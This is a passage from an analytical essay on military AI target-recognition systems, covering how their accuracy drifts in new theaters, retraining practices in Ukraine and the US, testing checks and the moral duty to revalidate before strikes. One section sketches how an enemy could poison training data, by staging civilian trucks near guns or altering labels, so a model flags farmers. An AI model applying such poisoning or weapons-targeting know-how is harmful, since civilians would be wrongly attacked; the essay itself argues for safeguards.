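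Official tests don't give the rate either. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe reported that six of seven manufacturers had passed defense ministry trials of drones that guide themselves onto moving ground targets. Those results only show that the drones worked when they were tested. To find out how their performance changes over time, the ministry would have to test the same versions again in December and March, against the vehicles Russia is using by then.

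For a proper measurement, analysts would first run the same version of a model on new footage each week, without retraining it. As in a local test, they would need independent evidence of what the vehicles were, including the ones the software missed. If the enemy hid half its trucks perfectly, a recall figure based only on footage of the drones' own strikes wouldn't change.

The results should also be separate for changed and unchanged vehicles, since

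overall recall = share unchanged × recall on unchanged + share changed × recall on changed

If the enemy has repainted 20 percent of its trucks, and the detector finds 90 percent of the old ones but 30 percent of the repainted ones, overall recall is 78 percent. That is only 12 points below the original 90 percent, but recall will fall to 30 percent once the enemy has repainted every truck. Measuring recall separately for repainted and other trucks also helps distinguish the effect of the new paint from that of the weather, because fog would have lowered recall for both groups.

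Analysts would need only about 140 confirmed military vehicles before the change and 140 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 78 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would also need a similar weekly sample of civilian vehicles, labeled by type, to see whether false alarms rise as developers respond. The civilian sample matters more for wrongful targeting, but an army under pressure to find trucks is less likely to collect it.

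Even with such a series, the army would learn about an enemy's change only after the change had begun to work. Zhang and colleagues estimate that writing a fix takes days to weeks and installing the updated software takes hours. They give no figure for how long it takes to notice the problem, calling that time "highly variable" and dependent on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. Of these, an army can control the spot checks, by regularly checking a random sample.

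Ukraine probably holds most of the footage such a study would need, but it has good reason not to publish the results, because Russia would learn from them which disguises work. It could still share them with the allied developers who train models on its data. A British company using frames filmed in 2024, for example, needs to know whether Russian trucks still look the same.

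## Retraining models during the fighting

Retraining a detector on pictures of the enemy's repainted trucks is safer than lowering its detection threshold. But retraining produces a new model, and the old model's test results don't automatically apply to it. An army that retrains every week can't run a full local test each time, because just labeling the test sample may take that long, so it has to decide how much testing each update needs before soldiers use it.

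Retraining is a cycle. Units collect footage, people label the vehicles in it, developers retrain the model, someone checks it, the army sends it to units, and analysts watch how it performs. The next round uses footage from that last step, so a mistake in one round can carry over into later ones.

### The cycle in Ukraine

Avengers, the Ukrainian defense ministry's recognition system, faced a sharp distribution shift early on. According to CSIS, volunteers began in 2022 by training models on video from fixed cameras along major roads that Russian columns were using. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, the columns disappeared from most roads and the models became less useful. The team switched to drone footage, which showed vehicles from different angles and at different sizes and resolutions.

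Most of the footage now comes from DELTA, the armed forces' digital map and command system, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The Modern War Institute at West Point reports that software in DELTA's video service detects a probable object, and a person classifies it only as far as the evidence supports, for example as "howitzer", "car" or "unknown". In the ministry's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* (2025), a deputy minister said that the training data grew by thousands of videos a day and that a dedicated team labeled them.

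Developers retrain small models on selected parts of the data from the fighting. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that most of the algorithms that guide Ukrainian drones in their final approach started as free open-source models. Ukrainians retrained them on battle data, often for one sector of the front and one type of drone.

The Avengers team checks the results with a separate set of images that developers can't use for training. It includes tanks in other colors and tanks hidden by camouflage, bushes or anti-drone nets. CSIS writes that this gives accurate assessments of false positives, but pictures of hidden tanks mainly show how often a model misses tanks. Measuring false positives requires pictures of things that aren't tanks, such as tractors under nets, and CSIS doesn't mention any.

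The ministry hasn't published a turnaround time for its image models. The closest available figure is for Zvook, a network of microphones that recognizes drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough examples, then updates all the stations remotely. Image models may take longer to retrain when vehicles are repainted. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Humphreys says that retraining for the striped trucks would take thousands of images.

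It is also unclear how much the retraining achieves. In August 2026 the ministry said that its system detected 70 percent of enemy targets, but it gave no false-alarm rate. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* attributes about the same detection figure to a 2025 announcement. The ministry may have repeated an old number, or a year of retraining may have only kept pace with Russian camouflage.

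No public account names the person who approves a new version for use. The ministry's listed criteria for companies joining its training platform concern their owners, location and sanctions, not how well their models work. Manufacturers can try products at a state testing ground, which ran more than 550 tests in its first year, but nothing published says that a retrained model must be tested there again.

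### Project Maven and the Navy's underwater drones

Project Maven used a faster cycle in its first deployments. In C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018), the project's deputy chief, Garry Floyd, described a button marked "train AI". If the software labeled a palm tree as a person, for example, an analyst could press the button to save the frames from before and after the error. Labelers outside the theater corrected them, a developer retrained the model, and the new version came back in about a day. Floyd said staff at Africa Command retrained the first algorithm six times in five days. According to UAS Vision, Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, said this took about eight days.

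Six quick retrainings evidently weren't enough, since the software that special operators disconnected in Somalia was apparently part of the same first deployment. The button also collected a lopsided sample, because analysts notice a box drawn around a palm tree more easily than a person with no box. Some of the best labelers were airmen waiting for orders or security clearances, who could tell a palm tree from a person but perhaps not a farmer's truck from a fighter's. Floyd mentioned no test or approval between retraining and release, though there may have been one.

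The US Navy's Project AMMO updates the models that underwater drones use to find mines. An official quoted by Latent AI, one of the project's five contractors, points out that the seabed looks different in the Red Sea than it does off Hawaii. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy cut the time for an update from six months to a few days, or by 97 percent, and used the new method in an exercise in the fall of 2023. *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, by Domino Data Lab, another contractor, reports that retraining time fell from 12 months to 6 days, and that the time to install a model on the drones fell from 6 months to 6 days. The project continued with a $16.5 million award in 2025, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025).

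The two accounts agree that an update now takes days, but neither reports whether the updated models were more accurate. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO* lists validation among the steps before a model goes back into use, but doesn't name who signs off. Quick updates also carry less risk on the seabed, where a false alarm usually leads only to a second look.

A Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 requires each part of the department to verify that an AI system's performance benchmarks are sufficient before deploying it, and to monitor them while the system is in use (Harper 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The organization that wants the system therefore verifies it. Harper doesn't say whether every retrained version counts as a new deployment.

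Some newer systems need no retraining. The system in *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) lets the user describe a target in words, or supply a few pictures of it, just before a flight. In a test on 410 unexploded munitions lying on airfield runways, recall ranged from 28 percent for artillery shells, which have few distinctive features to describe, to 95 percent for one kind of small bomb. Current vision-language models would probably do better. But such changes need the same checks as a retrained model, because a soldier who types "heavy truck with a canvas cover" changes the target list within seconds, and nobody has checked how many grain trucks fit the description.

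### How an update can do harm

Retraining adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the images supplied. If those images show only the enemy's new trucks, nothing in the procedure preserves what the model had learned about older tanks or ambulances. Engineers call the loss of this earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. Similarly, in Shaya's radar experiment, adding new images of 30 vehicle types made a network worse at recognizing the other 10.

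In a test set of 1,000 vehicles, an update that correctly identified 30 more tanks but misidentified 10 more ambulances would raise overall accuracy by 2 percentage points. Developers can reduce forgetting by including old images in every retraining, but they still have to test each category separately.

An update can also change the effect of a score threshold. Floyd said some Maven operators might want to see only detections scored at 80 percent or higher, while others might go down to 20. If a retrained model scores everything higher, the same setting flags more civilian vehicles.

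Wrong labels are another risk. The Avengers team built models to help analysts label footage, which is sensible when there are millions of frames. But if a tired analyst accepts a model's suggestion that a tractor is a howitzer, the new model is trained on that mistake.

An enemy could also plant bad data without breaking into a database. It might park grain trucks beside its guns for a week, where drones will film them, so that the next model associates grain trucks with artillery. It could then use the resulting attacks on farmers as propaganda. Someone with access to the labels could corrupt the data more directly. Changing 200 labels would affect only 0.004 percent of a collection of 5 million frames, but if all 200 were on a particular truck that appears in only 1,000 frames, a fifth of the model's examples of that truck would be wrong. No public report appears to document such an attack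 on a military dataset, though an army that discovered one would have good reason to keep it secret.

Even genuine footage is unrepresentative if it comes mostly from strikes. Suppose a road carries equal numbers of an old and a new type of enemy vehicle, and the detector finds 90 percent of the old type and 40 percent of the new. If drones strike whatever it finds, the new type makes up only 31 percent of the vehicles in the strike footage. Retraining on that footage gives the detector fewer examples of the type it misses more often. The footage also omits civilian trucks that the detector correctly ignored.

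The most dangerous feedback loop begins when nobody checks what a strike hit. If a drone destroys a farmer's truck and the unit reports a military one, the video may go into the training data under the wrong label. The next model is then more likely to flag similar trucks. As with the decoys in Kosovo, the strike reports also make the model's precision look high, because they count these mistakes as correct hits.

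Drone strikes in Ukraine are hard to check because there are so many of them. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports more than 200,000 logged in June 2026 alone. It is also much harder to confirm whose truck a drone hit than to confirm that it hit a truck. Units have a reason to report success, since they can earn points for reporting distant targets and more if someone confirms a hit, according to the ministry's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*. UNITED24 Media's *Army+ Revolutionizes Military Reporting With 9,000 Enemy Targets Destroyed in February* says that each report in a related app is verified, but does not explain how.

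### Four more enemy vehicles, twenty more civilian trucks

A hypothetical example shows how an update that improves recall can also make a system more dangerous. Of 1,000 vehicles on a road, 10 are an old type of enemy vehicle, 10 are a new type, and 980 are civilian trucks. The update raises recall on the new type from 40 to 80 percent and leaves recall on the old type at 90 percent, but it also raises the false-alarm rate on trucks from 1 to 3 percent.

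The last column of the table shows the same update with a stricter threshold, chosen to bring the false-alarm rate back to 1 percent. The column's figures assume that the scores for each kind of vehicle follow bell curves of equal width.

| | Old model | Update | Update with stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old type found, of 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| New type found, of 10 | 4 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Civilian trucks flagged, of 980 | 10 | 29 | 10 |
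| Precision | 57% | 37% | 60% |

The developer can truthfully report that the update doubles recall on the new vehicle type. The updated system finds 4 more enemy vehicles but wrongly flags about 20 more trucks, so only about one in six of the additional flags is correct.

At the stricter threshold, the updated model makes no more wrong flags than the old one and finds 14.5 enemy vehicles instead of 13. So only about 1.5 of the 4 extra finds come from better recognition, and the rest come from flagging more of everything. An army should compare the two versions at the same false-alarm rate before deciding that it needs the new one.

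The harm from the original update depends on how the system is used. If it marks video for analysts, they have 20 more vehicles to look at for every 1,000 that pass. If operators approve attacks on one in 20 of the wrongly flagged vehicles, the update leads to about one more attack on a civilian truck per 1,000 vehicles. If a weapon attacks whatever the system flags, all 20 drivers are in danger.

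### Checks that take hours

The most useful quick check is a fixed set of civilian cases that every release must pass. Once people have collected and labeled the images, software can run the test in minutes. With 1,000 different civilian trucks in the set, the old model in the example would wrongly flag about 10 and the update about 30. A limit of 18 false flags would pass about 99 percent of models as good as the old one and stop about 99 percent of models as bad as the update.

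Buses, ambulances and farm vehicles need their own error limits. Older enemy types do too, to show whether retraining has made the model worse at recognizing them. Developers shouldn't see the test images, just as in a full local test. The testers should add new cases as civilian traffic changes and keep the old ones so that they can compare releases.

Testers can also run the old and new versions on yesterday's video from a busy road and check only the vehicles on which the versions disagree. In the example, that is about 24 in every 1,000, which takes 47 minutes at two minutes each. This shows what the update would change, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

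The army can then release the update to a few units first. If only five units in 100 receive it, a bad version will affect far fewer vehicles. A rise in the number of flags can give early warning of a problem without labeled data. In the example, flags double from 23 to 46 per 1,000 vehicles. More enemy traffic could also cause a rise, so the trial units should compare their counts with those of units using the old version on similar roads. The trial needs busy roads, because the army cannot learn how the update handles trucks where there are none. An armed trial there would put drivers at risk, so the first units should use the update only to mark video.

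Units also need to be able to restore the previous model if an update performs badly. If each drone or control station keeps a copy, an operator can switch back without waiting for a download over a jammed link. Records of every flag and strike should include the model's version number so that people can tell which model caused a problem. Restoring the previous model is only a partial remedy, since it still misses the enemy's new vehicles.

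A weapon should never learn while it is armed. If a drone changed its model's weights after each flight, it would carry a model nobody had tested, and soon no two drones would carry the same one. Drones can still record footage for developers to use later. The same ban should cover new target descriptions that a soldier types in after the checks are over.

Finally, someone outside the unit should review a random sample of strikes before the footage enters the training data. One percent of Ukraine's strikes in June would be about 67 a day. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 22 hours a day, enough work for three or four people. The reviewers shouldn't earn points for confirmed hits, and they should be free to answer "unknown". Developers should leave the unknown cases out of training, or at least not label them as military. Many strikes in enemy-held territory may be unknown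 cases, so developers should be cautious about training on footage from there.

All of this might take three hours, apart from the trial with a few units and the review of strikes. That is less than 2 percent of a weekly cycle.

### Approving a range of updates in advance

Both the Red Cross guide and the Pentagon's directive call for legal review of modified weapons, and retraining modifies the software that picks out targets. But lawyers can't review every update from scratch, because an army with 20 specialized models, each retrained weekly, would need 1,040 reviews a year.

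One solution is to review a plan for changes instead of each change. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for some medical software, whose makers can have planned updates approved along with the product. For a detector, the plan would state which targets, sensors and areas it covers, where new training images may come from, which tests each release must pass, and who must sign off on it. A release that stays within the plan would need only the tests and the signature, and lawyers would review any that goes outside it.

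| Change | Covered by the plan? |
|---|---|
| New images of a listed vehicle in new paint | Yes, if it passes every test |
| A new military type with no civilian lookalike | Yes, if the plan allows additions and sets a test for them |
| A lower threshold | Only within the tested range |
| A broader category, such as "any heavy truck" | No |
| A new sensor or a new region | No |
| A move from marking video to choosing targets | No |

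The limits must be relative to the version that the lawyers first reviewed, not the latest one. If each release could raise the false-alarm rate by 0.2 percentage points over the one before, ten releases could take it from 1 to 3 percent, even though each increase would look small. A plan should also have an expiry date, like any other approval.

With advance approval, a commander must still verify targets in each attack. Advance approval also depends on good tests. If lawyers approve a plan that has no test cases involving civilians, nobody checks the releases made under it for harm to civilians. No state appears to have published a plan for approving a weapon's releases in advance.

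### The ethics of releasing an untested update

Developers sometimes send a new model to the front before anyone has tested it on civilian cases. There are serious arguments for allowing this.

One argument for deploying an untested update is that the old model is failing too, and keeping it may be worse. This argument is most convincing when the old model is harming civilians, for example by flagging ambulances, and the update is meant to stop that. It is much weaker when the old model is missing enemy trucks, because the update may then move the risk from soldiers to civilian drivers. Developers can avoid part of that problem by running both models and acting only on vehicles that both flag, so that the update can remove flags but not add any. This method won't help find enemy trucks that the old model misses, such as repainted ones, so it suits only updates meant to reduce false alarms.

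Another argument for skipping tests is that delay can get people killed. A truck that gets through may carry shells that land on soldiers or on a town. But this justifies skipping only the testing that would cause a harmful delay. If the 1,000 vehicles in the example pass in a day, a three-hour check means missing, on average, about half an enemy vehicle that the update would have found. That is a real harm, but it is small compared with wrongly flagging 20 trucks a day. The argument is strongest in air defense, where an entire raid can take place within three hours. An untested update that helps recognize a new attack drone also endangers few civilians if there are no civilian aircraft in the area.

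The third argument is that a state under invasion has few options. "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible," the scholar Andrew Hoskins says in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. He is probably right about what states will do, but the threat justifies only updates for which the defender has no workable substitute, such as onboard recognition for drones whose radio links the enemy jams. It doesn't justify updates by the invader, or by a country that buys the same model and has time to test it in peace. Ukraine itself has kept some rules despite the threat. The same article reports that its defense ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets.

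Hoskins doubts that a human check makes an untested model acceptable, because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority. If he is right, an update with three times as many false alarms will lead to more wrongful attacks even if a person approves each one. He has not measured this effect, but a local test that includes the operators could check for it.

One objection is that the risk falls on people who never accepted it. Soldiers belong to the organization that chose the update and may benefit from it, but a truck driver behind Russian lines has no say. In occupied territory, that driver may well be a Ukrainian citizen whom the army is fighting to free. The objection applies to any update that could make a system flag more vehicles or people on roads with civilian traffic. It has little force against updates to a seabed mine detector, a tool that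 only marks video, or a weapon confined to an area where there really are no civilians.

Urgency also tends to become permanent. Russia's full-scale invasion is nearly five years old, and developers have had a good reason to hurry every week. A shortcut that made sense in March 2022, when the alternative was no detector, is much harder to defend as routine practice. This objection applies mainly to regular updates, which developers can plan for, and hardly at all to the first response to a new weapon.

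These arguments allow for some untested releases: updates that can only remove flags, those for air defense where no civilians fly, and those to tools that can't lead directly to an attack. They don't justify skipping the short checks for a model that helps choose vehicles to strike on roads that civilians use. To keep untested releases from becoming routine, an army could require units to go back to the earlier version 72 hours after any emergency release, unless the new version has passed the checks by then.

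## How strict the moral duty to revalidate is

Skipping a short check on a weekly update is a modest gamble compared with sending a system to a war in which nobody has tested it. The law leaves armies much discretion over when to retest, so whether they may take the larger gamble is partly a moral question. The argument that they may not goes like this:

1. People who use lethal force must take feasible care not to kill the innocent.
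2. A recognition system's accuracy in one theater is weak evidence of its accuracy in another.
3. The people who build, buy and deploy these systems know this, or should.
4. They can often test a system in the new theater before relying on it.
5. Failing to take feasible care against a risk one should have noticed is negligent. Knowingly taking such a risk without a good enough reason is reckless.
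6. So where a test is feasible, using an untested system to choose targets in a new theater is negligent, or reckless if the people responsible recognized the risk and had no good enough reason to take it.

### How well the premises hold

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, but people disagree about how much care it requires. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) argues that not intending to kill civilians isn't enough. Civilians have a right to "due care", and "if saving civilian lives means risking soldier's lives, the risk must be accepted". One of his examples is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first, although any Germans inside could then have come out shooting. Walzer considers this ordinary good soldiering, not heroism.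 The philosopher Jeff McMahan describes a similar view as dominant in just war theory, namely that combatants must accept a greater risk to themselves rather than impose a smaller one on civilians, up to a disputed threshold.

Walzer says soldiers must accept risk to protect civilians, roughly up to the point where any more would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. In 1943, Norwegian commandos attacked a heavy-water plant at Vemork on foot because bombing it was more likely to hurt civilians. Thirty-four people had died in an earlier attempt. Spending a week filming trucks to revalidate a system is usually a much smaller sacrifice.

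Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, defends Walzer's conclusion but points out that whether soldiers are shifting risk onto civilians or bravely taking on extra risk depends on the baseline, and nobody has agreed on one. Software raises the same problem. An untested detector may make a road safer if the army would otherwise shell it, but creates the danger if the army would otherwise leave it alone. Luban also thinks it makes more sense to expect such decisions from an officer writing rules at headquarters than from a soldier under fire. People are usually in an office, with time to think, when they decide to move a system to a new war, so it is fair to hold them to a strict duty to revalidate it.

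Premise 2 is true of most systems that learn from images, though less so for small changes. On the radar benchmark, a new frequency band lowered accuracy by a few points, and a new scene eliminated most of it. The premise is weaker for weapons that detect one simple signal. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which argues that autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate, gives the example of missiles that home in on radar emissions. If such a weapon works reliably, its mistakes are fairly predictable, because they involve civilian objects that match the same profile. An army could look for those objects without a full field test.

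Engineers have known about the problem since at least the 1990s, which supports premise 3. It also occurs outside the military. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, cites skin cancer software that does poorly on darker skin because developers trained it mostly on fair-skinned patients. Robbins argues that anyone who knows of such a gap should test the software on the missing group or restrict its use to the groups the data covers. Robbins is writing about AI in general, but the reasoning applies with more force to weapons, because a truck driver mistaken for a target can't ask for a second opinion as a patient can.

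But a commander may never have heard of distribution shift. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. That excuses a commander whose supplier hid the gaps in the data, but not one who could have asked and didn't. Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* explains that rules on command responsibility often refer to information that put an officer "on notice" of a likely violation. A memo warning that the training data contains no civilian trucks would put a commander on notice in the moral sense, and going ahead without a good reason would then be reckless, not just negligent. Because reading such a memo increases a person's responsibility, people have an incentive not to read it, so the duty of care has to include a duty to find out.

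Premise 4 is qualified with "often", and it fails where nobody can establish what the vehicles in the footage were. In those cases the conclusion doesn't follow as stated, but premise 1 still requires whatever care remains possible. Robbins suggests "envelopment", which means confining a machine to surroundings where its mistakes can't do harm. A machine that might fire bullets at any moment could be acceptable inside a bulletproof room. A detector could similarly be limited to marking video for analysts, or to searching an area with no civilians. Robbins considers it unethical to use an algorithm outside testing "when we are ignorant with regard to how successful it is".

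Premise 5 is mostly a matter of definition, and it applies even if nothing goes wrong. An army whose untested detector happens to work has still been careless, like a driver who runs a red light at an empty crossing. It is harder to decide what counts as a good enough reason. In a 2006 preface, Walzer considered the argument that invading Iraq might have looked worthwhile if one was optimistic about how much harm the war would do. He replied that "we are not allowed that kind of optimism" when the risks fall on other people. A developer who assumes that the detector will probably classify the local buses correctly is optimistic in the same way.

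Some philosophers add that whoever deploys an unpredictable weapon must accept responsibility in advance for everything it does, even what nobody could foresee. They think people may take this risk with non-lethal weapons, but not with lethal ones, because somebody else could die. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* rejects such a general ban and argues that what matters is whether a weapon is "predictable enough for a particular mission". That seems right, but an army that hasn't tested a detector locally usually can't tell whether it is predictable enough. Accepting responsibility in advance doesn't solve this problem or protect the people the detector might misidentify.

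### Kabul and human error

Soldiers also go to new theaters without having their eyesight re-examined, and they make terrible mistakes. On August 29, 2021, an American drone crew in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. A suicide bomber had attacked the airport three days earlier, and the military was expecting another attack. The military watched Ahmadi's white Toyota for hours and mistook the water containers he loaded for explosives. Just Security reports that the inspector general's investigation cited confirmation bias.

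Kraus reports that a member of the Project Maven team, which played no part in the strike, later blamed Google's resistance to the project for the deaths. He claimed on LinkedIn that the ten people would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds without delay. Another team member said of an earlier friendly-fire incident, "The machine can't be worse than a human". Just Security suggests instead that an algorithm may have picked out the car, but offers no evidence and concedes that it is impossible to know. Kraus's account is more credible on this point.

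The claim that Maven would have prevented the strike is a guess. Software might have spotted the children, as Maven once spotted a hidden man whom people had missed. But the crew mainly misjudged who Ahmadi was and what he was carrying. A detector that correctly labeled a car, a man and some containers would not have corrected that mistake, and one trained on footage of car bombers might have made the crew more certain. A machine can also be worse than a human, as Maven's poor start in Somalia suggests.

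The Kabul case is also poor evidence about new theaters, because American forces had been in Afghanistan for almost 20 years. It does show that long experience in a place doesn't prevent such errors.

Armies do prepare soldiers for a new theater with briefings, exercises and new rules of engagement, and the misidentification of friendly T-72s by soldiers in Germany shows why they need to. A soldier who sees a strange vehicle can also ask somebody what it is. A crew's mistake about water containers leads to one strike, but if a model misclassifies timber trucks, every drone that carries a copy has the same error.

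The duty to revalidate therefore holds even though people make mistakes too. Human error is a reason to test people as well as software. It also changes what counts as enough testing for the software, because it would be wrong to hold back software just for making some mistakes if it makes far fewer than the people it would replace.

### Delay, certainty and a reckless enemy

Waiting for a test can cost lives. Suppose an army thinks its detector is equally likely to have a precision of 95 or 45 percent on the new roads. Each attack on a real target saves one life, and each attack on a civilian vehicle kills two people. Attacks then do more good than harm only if

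precision > harm of a wrong attack / (harm of a wrong attack + benefit of a right one) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 67 percent

The army's average estimate of the detector's precision is 70 percent, just above the threshold. Without a test, it can expect 100 attacks to save 70 lives and take 60, for a net gain of 10. If it tests first and uses the detector only if precision turns out to be 95 percent, the net gain is 85 lives then and zero otherwise, or 42.5 on average. Testing more than quadruples the expected benefit, even though using the detector untested already looked worthwhile.

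The cost of testing is the attacks the army can't make in the meantime. With these numbers, it should still test first as long as

42.5 × (1 − share of attacks lost by waiting) > 10

This holds unless the army would have made more than about three-quarters of its attacks in the war during the wait. That could happen in a three-day battle, but not in a war that lasts years. The calculation assumes that the test gives the right answer and that the army has no other way to stop the trucks. It also counts killing a civilian as no worse than failing to save somebody. Most people think killing is worse, which would favor testing even more. Urgency can therefore weaken the duty to revalidate, or suspend it for a few days in a true emergency, but not remove it.

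No test gives full assurance, but a test can still reveal common errors. The duty to revalidate therefore still holds, though it cannot require certainty, a standard no weapon or soldier could meet.

The last objection is that an enemy that skips tests will move faster. General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in support of Ukraine, told Manson that "your adversaries are going to choose for you". An enemy's haste can shorten the time available, which affects the duty in the same way as any other urgency. But untested systems also waste munitions and hit friendly forces, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks. An army that fears being too slow can collect images and run tests in peacetime for the places where it expects to fight. And civilians are still owed care when another army is careless. This objection may weaken the duty where a few days would decide a battle, but elsewhere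 it is mainly an argument for testing earlier.

### Three positions and two wars

The strictest position is that nobody may use a system to choose targets in a new theater before testing it there. Robbins comes close to this in holding that it is unethical to deploy a machine if creating safe surroundings for it is too difficult. An absolute bar is simple, and it makes skipping the tests harder to excuse as a long war goes on. Its weakness is that it applies no matter what the alternative is. UNITED24 Media reports that interceptor drones, some of them AI-assisted, account for nearly 30 percent of Ukraine's aerial kills. A newly invaded country that received such drones from another war would have to leave them unused during the first raids, even if no civilian aircraft were flying.

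A scaled duty would require more testing when more civilians are at risk, when there is more time, and when the army has better alternatives. This fits Walzer's comparison with a gas company, whose workmen must normally follow strict safety rules but may relax them if a neighboring street is about to explode. However, officials can stretch the word "urgent" to cover anything. In *Proportionality and Responsibility*, Walzer (2020) complains that planners stretched proportionality in the same way, until almost any number of civilian deaths was acceptable. He offers no exact measure of the risk soldiers must take, but writes that "if we can't say how much, we can sometimes say: not enough".

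He also imagines a junior officer proposing a plan that lowers the risk to soldiers by raising it for civilians, and he thinks the army should reject it. An officer who wants to replace risky patrols with an untested detector may be proposing such a plan.

The most permissive position is that software only has to match the human judgment available. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* supports a similar comparison, but between two weapons. In its example, an army can destroy a headquarters with a bomb, which would kill the five to ten civilians inside, or send in an armed drone, which is expected to kill three to five of them because it mistakes mops for rifles. The article concludes that the army should use the drone and that choosing the bomb would be illegal.

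The army in that example knows how often the drone makes mistakes. In a new theater it doesn't know the error rate, and it can't show that the software is no worse than people without testing both there, so this position requires much the same test as the others. Its standard is also too low when a better result is feasible, because due care means reducing the danger to civilians, not just keeping it at its current level.

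The three positions give different answers in a war of defense. Suppose a country was invaded on Monday. An ally has sent drones with a detector trained on data from a desert war, the enemy is jamming radio links, and armored columns are approaching the capital on roads that refugees are also using. A contrasting case is a campaign abroad that an army has planned for months.

| Position | Defense against the invasion | Planned campaign abroad |
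|---|---|---|
| Absolute bar | No use against targets until tested, even if the capital may fall first | No use against targets until tested |
| Scaled duty | Immediate use on roads that refugees have left; use elsewhere after quick checks; a full test as soon as possible | A full test before the first strike |
| No worse than people | Use if there is good reason to think it makes no more mistakes than exhausted crews | Use only if it matches rested crews who have time to check, which requires a test |

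The bar seems too strict for the defender. If lookouts confirm that a road contains only an enemy column, the untested detector endangers few civilians, and many people could die if it goes unused. The human standard seems too lax, because exhausted crews are easy to match and the refugees could be better protected. The scaled duty is the most sensible of the three. It is also easier for the defender to meet than it might seem, because the defender is at home and can film its own buses that afternoon, already knowing what they are. By the second month, it should have run a full test.

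All three positions require testing before a planned campaign, so an attacker can't escape the duty by choosing a more lenient theory. The American air war on Iran in 2026 was a planned campaign, but there appears to be no public information on how far the recognition models used there had been tested on Iranian traffic. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla estimates that American forces hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, which would leave just under three minutes for each. He blames the mistakes on the Air Force's obsession with speed. His article is an opinion piece, and he attributes the Minab strike to AI more firmly than the evidence allows, but he is right that the speed was a choice. Planners who set both the date and the pace can't justify skipping tests by citing lack of time.

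Unlike a defender, an attacker can't send people to check whose truck is parked in an Iranian village. But it can still use satellite images, film similar traffic in a neighboring country, and limit the software to what it has been able to test. It should do this even if it means planning fewer targets for the first day.

The duty to revalidate does not depend on who started the war. Walzer holds that enemy civilians have the same rights as one's own, whatever we think of the war. An invaded country may do more with an untested system because it has less time and fewer alternatives, but only until the emergency ends.

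### What developers, exporters and commanders owe

Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* discusses a scenario in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants and the public debate focuses entirely on its operator. The article argues that this leaves out the developers, the designers and the planner who authorized the weapon for that environment, each of whom knows or controls something the operator doesn't.

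Developers know what is in the training data, and they owe the buyer an honest account of what it includes, what it lacks and the conditions in which they have tested the system. Robbins lists five things people need to know before using such a machine responsibly: its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. A developer who knows that the data includes no civilian trucks, and sells the system for use on busy roads without saying so, is reckless even though someone else gives the order to fire.

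An exporting state decides whether the system leaves the country. It can make a license conditional on a local test, supply test sites and analysts to a buyer that has none, and stop sending updates if the buyer refuses to test. A contract clause that makes the buyer responsible for everything may settle who pays without settling who was careless. If the exporter has good reason to expect that no one will test the system, it shares the blame for any harm that results. The same applies to an ally helping an invaded country, although in the first week its duty may be to send an engineer with the drones rather than withhold them.

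Commanders decide where and when to use the system. They can't be expected to audit a neural network, but they can ask which version they have, where it was tested, and among what civilian population. Good experience with last year's version in another country doesn't answer those questions. The Future of Life Institute notes that a soldier trained on one M777 howitzer can operate any other, while weapons that learn are less interchangeable. If the answers are bad, the commander has to restrict the system or do without it. Just Security's proposal that commanders sign off on local validation would at least make it hard to claim later that nobody had asked about the system's testing.

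These duties overlap deliberately, because if each party could assume that another had run the test, perhaps no one would run it. One party's blame also doesn't automatically reduce another's. A commander whom the developer misled is less to blame, but a commander's failure to ask doesn't excuse a developer who kept quiet.

### Civilians who appear in no training set

The civilians of the new theater have the most to lose, and they had no part in any of these decisions. Luban describes a dispute over whether an army owes such civilians less than its own. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argued that a state must put its soldiers at risk to spare its own civilians, or those under its control, but need not do so to spare others. Walzer and Avishai Margalit replied with imagined cases in which the hostages in a captured kibbutz are Israelis, then American supporters of Israel, then American critics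 of Israel, and finally villagers from Lebanon. If the soldiers must take the same care in every case, their duty can't depend on the hostages' nationality. Luban adds that the law doesn't distinguish between civilians by nationality.

The same method works for software. We can ask whether the army would use this detector, with these test results, to choose targets on a road full of its own citizens if enemy vehicles were among them. If it would insist on a local test at home, it owes people abroad one too, because they are no less important, even though distance may make the test harder to carry out.

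A military that moves a target-recognition system to a new war owes the civilians there a local test of how the system classifies them before it can get them killed. The test should include their vehicles, clothes and habits. Where a test is impossible, the military should keep the system off their roads unless there is a real emergency and the alternatives are worse. Leaving these civilians out of the training data isn't in itself a wrong, because a model may handle unfamiliar buses well and few people would want an army to film them more than it has to.

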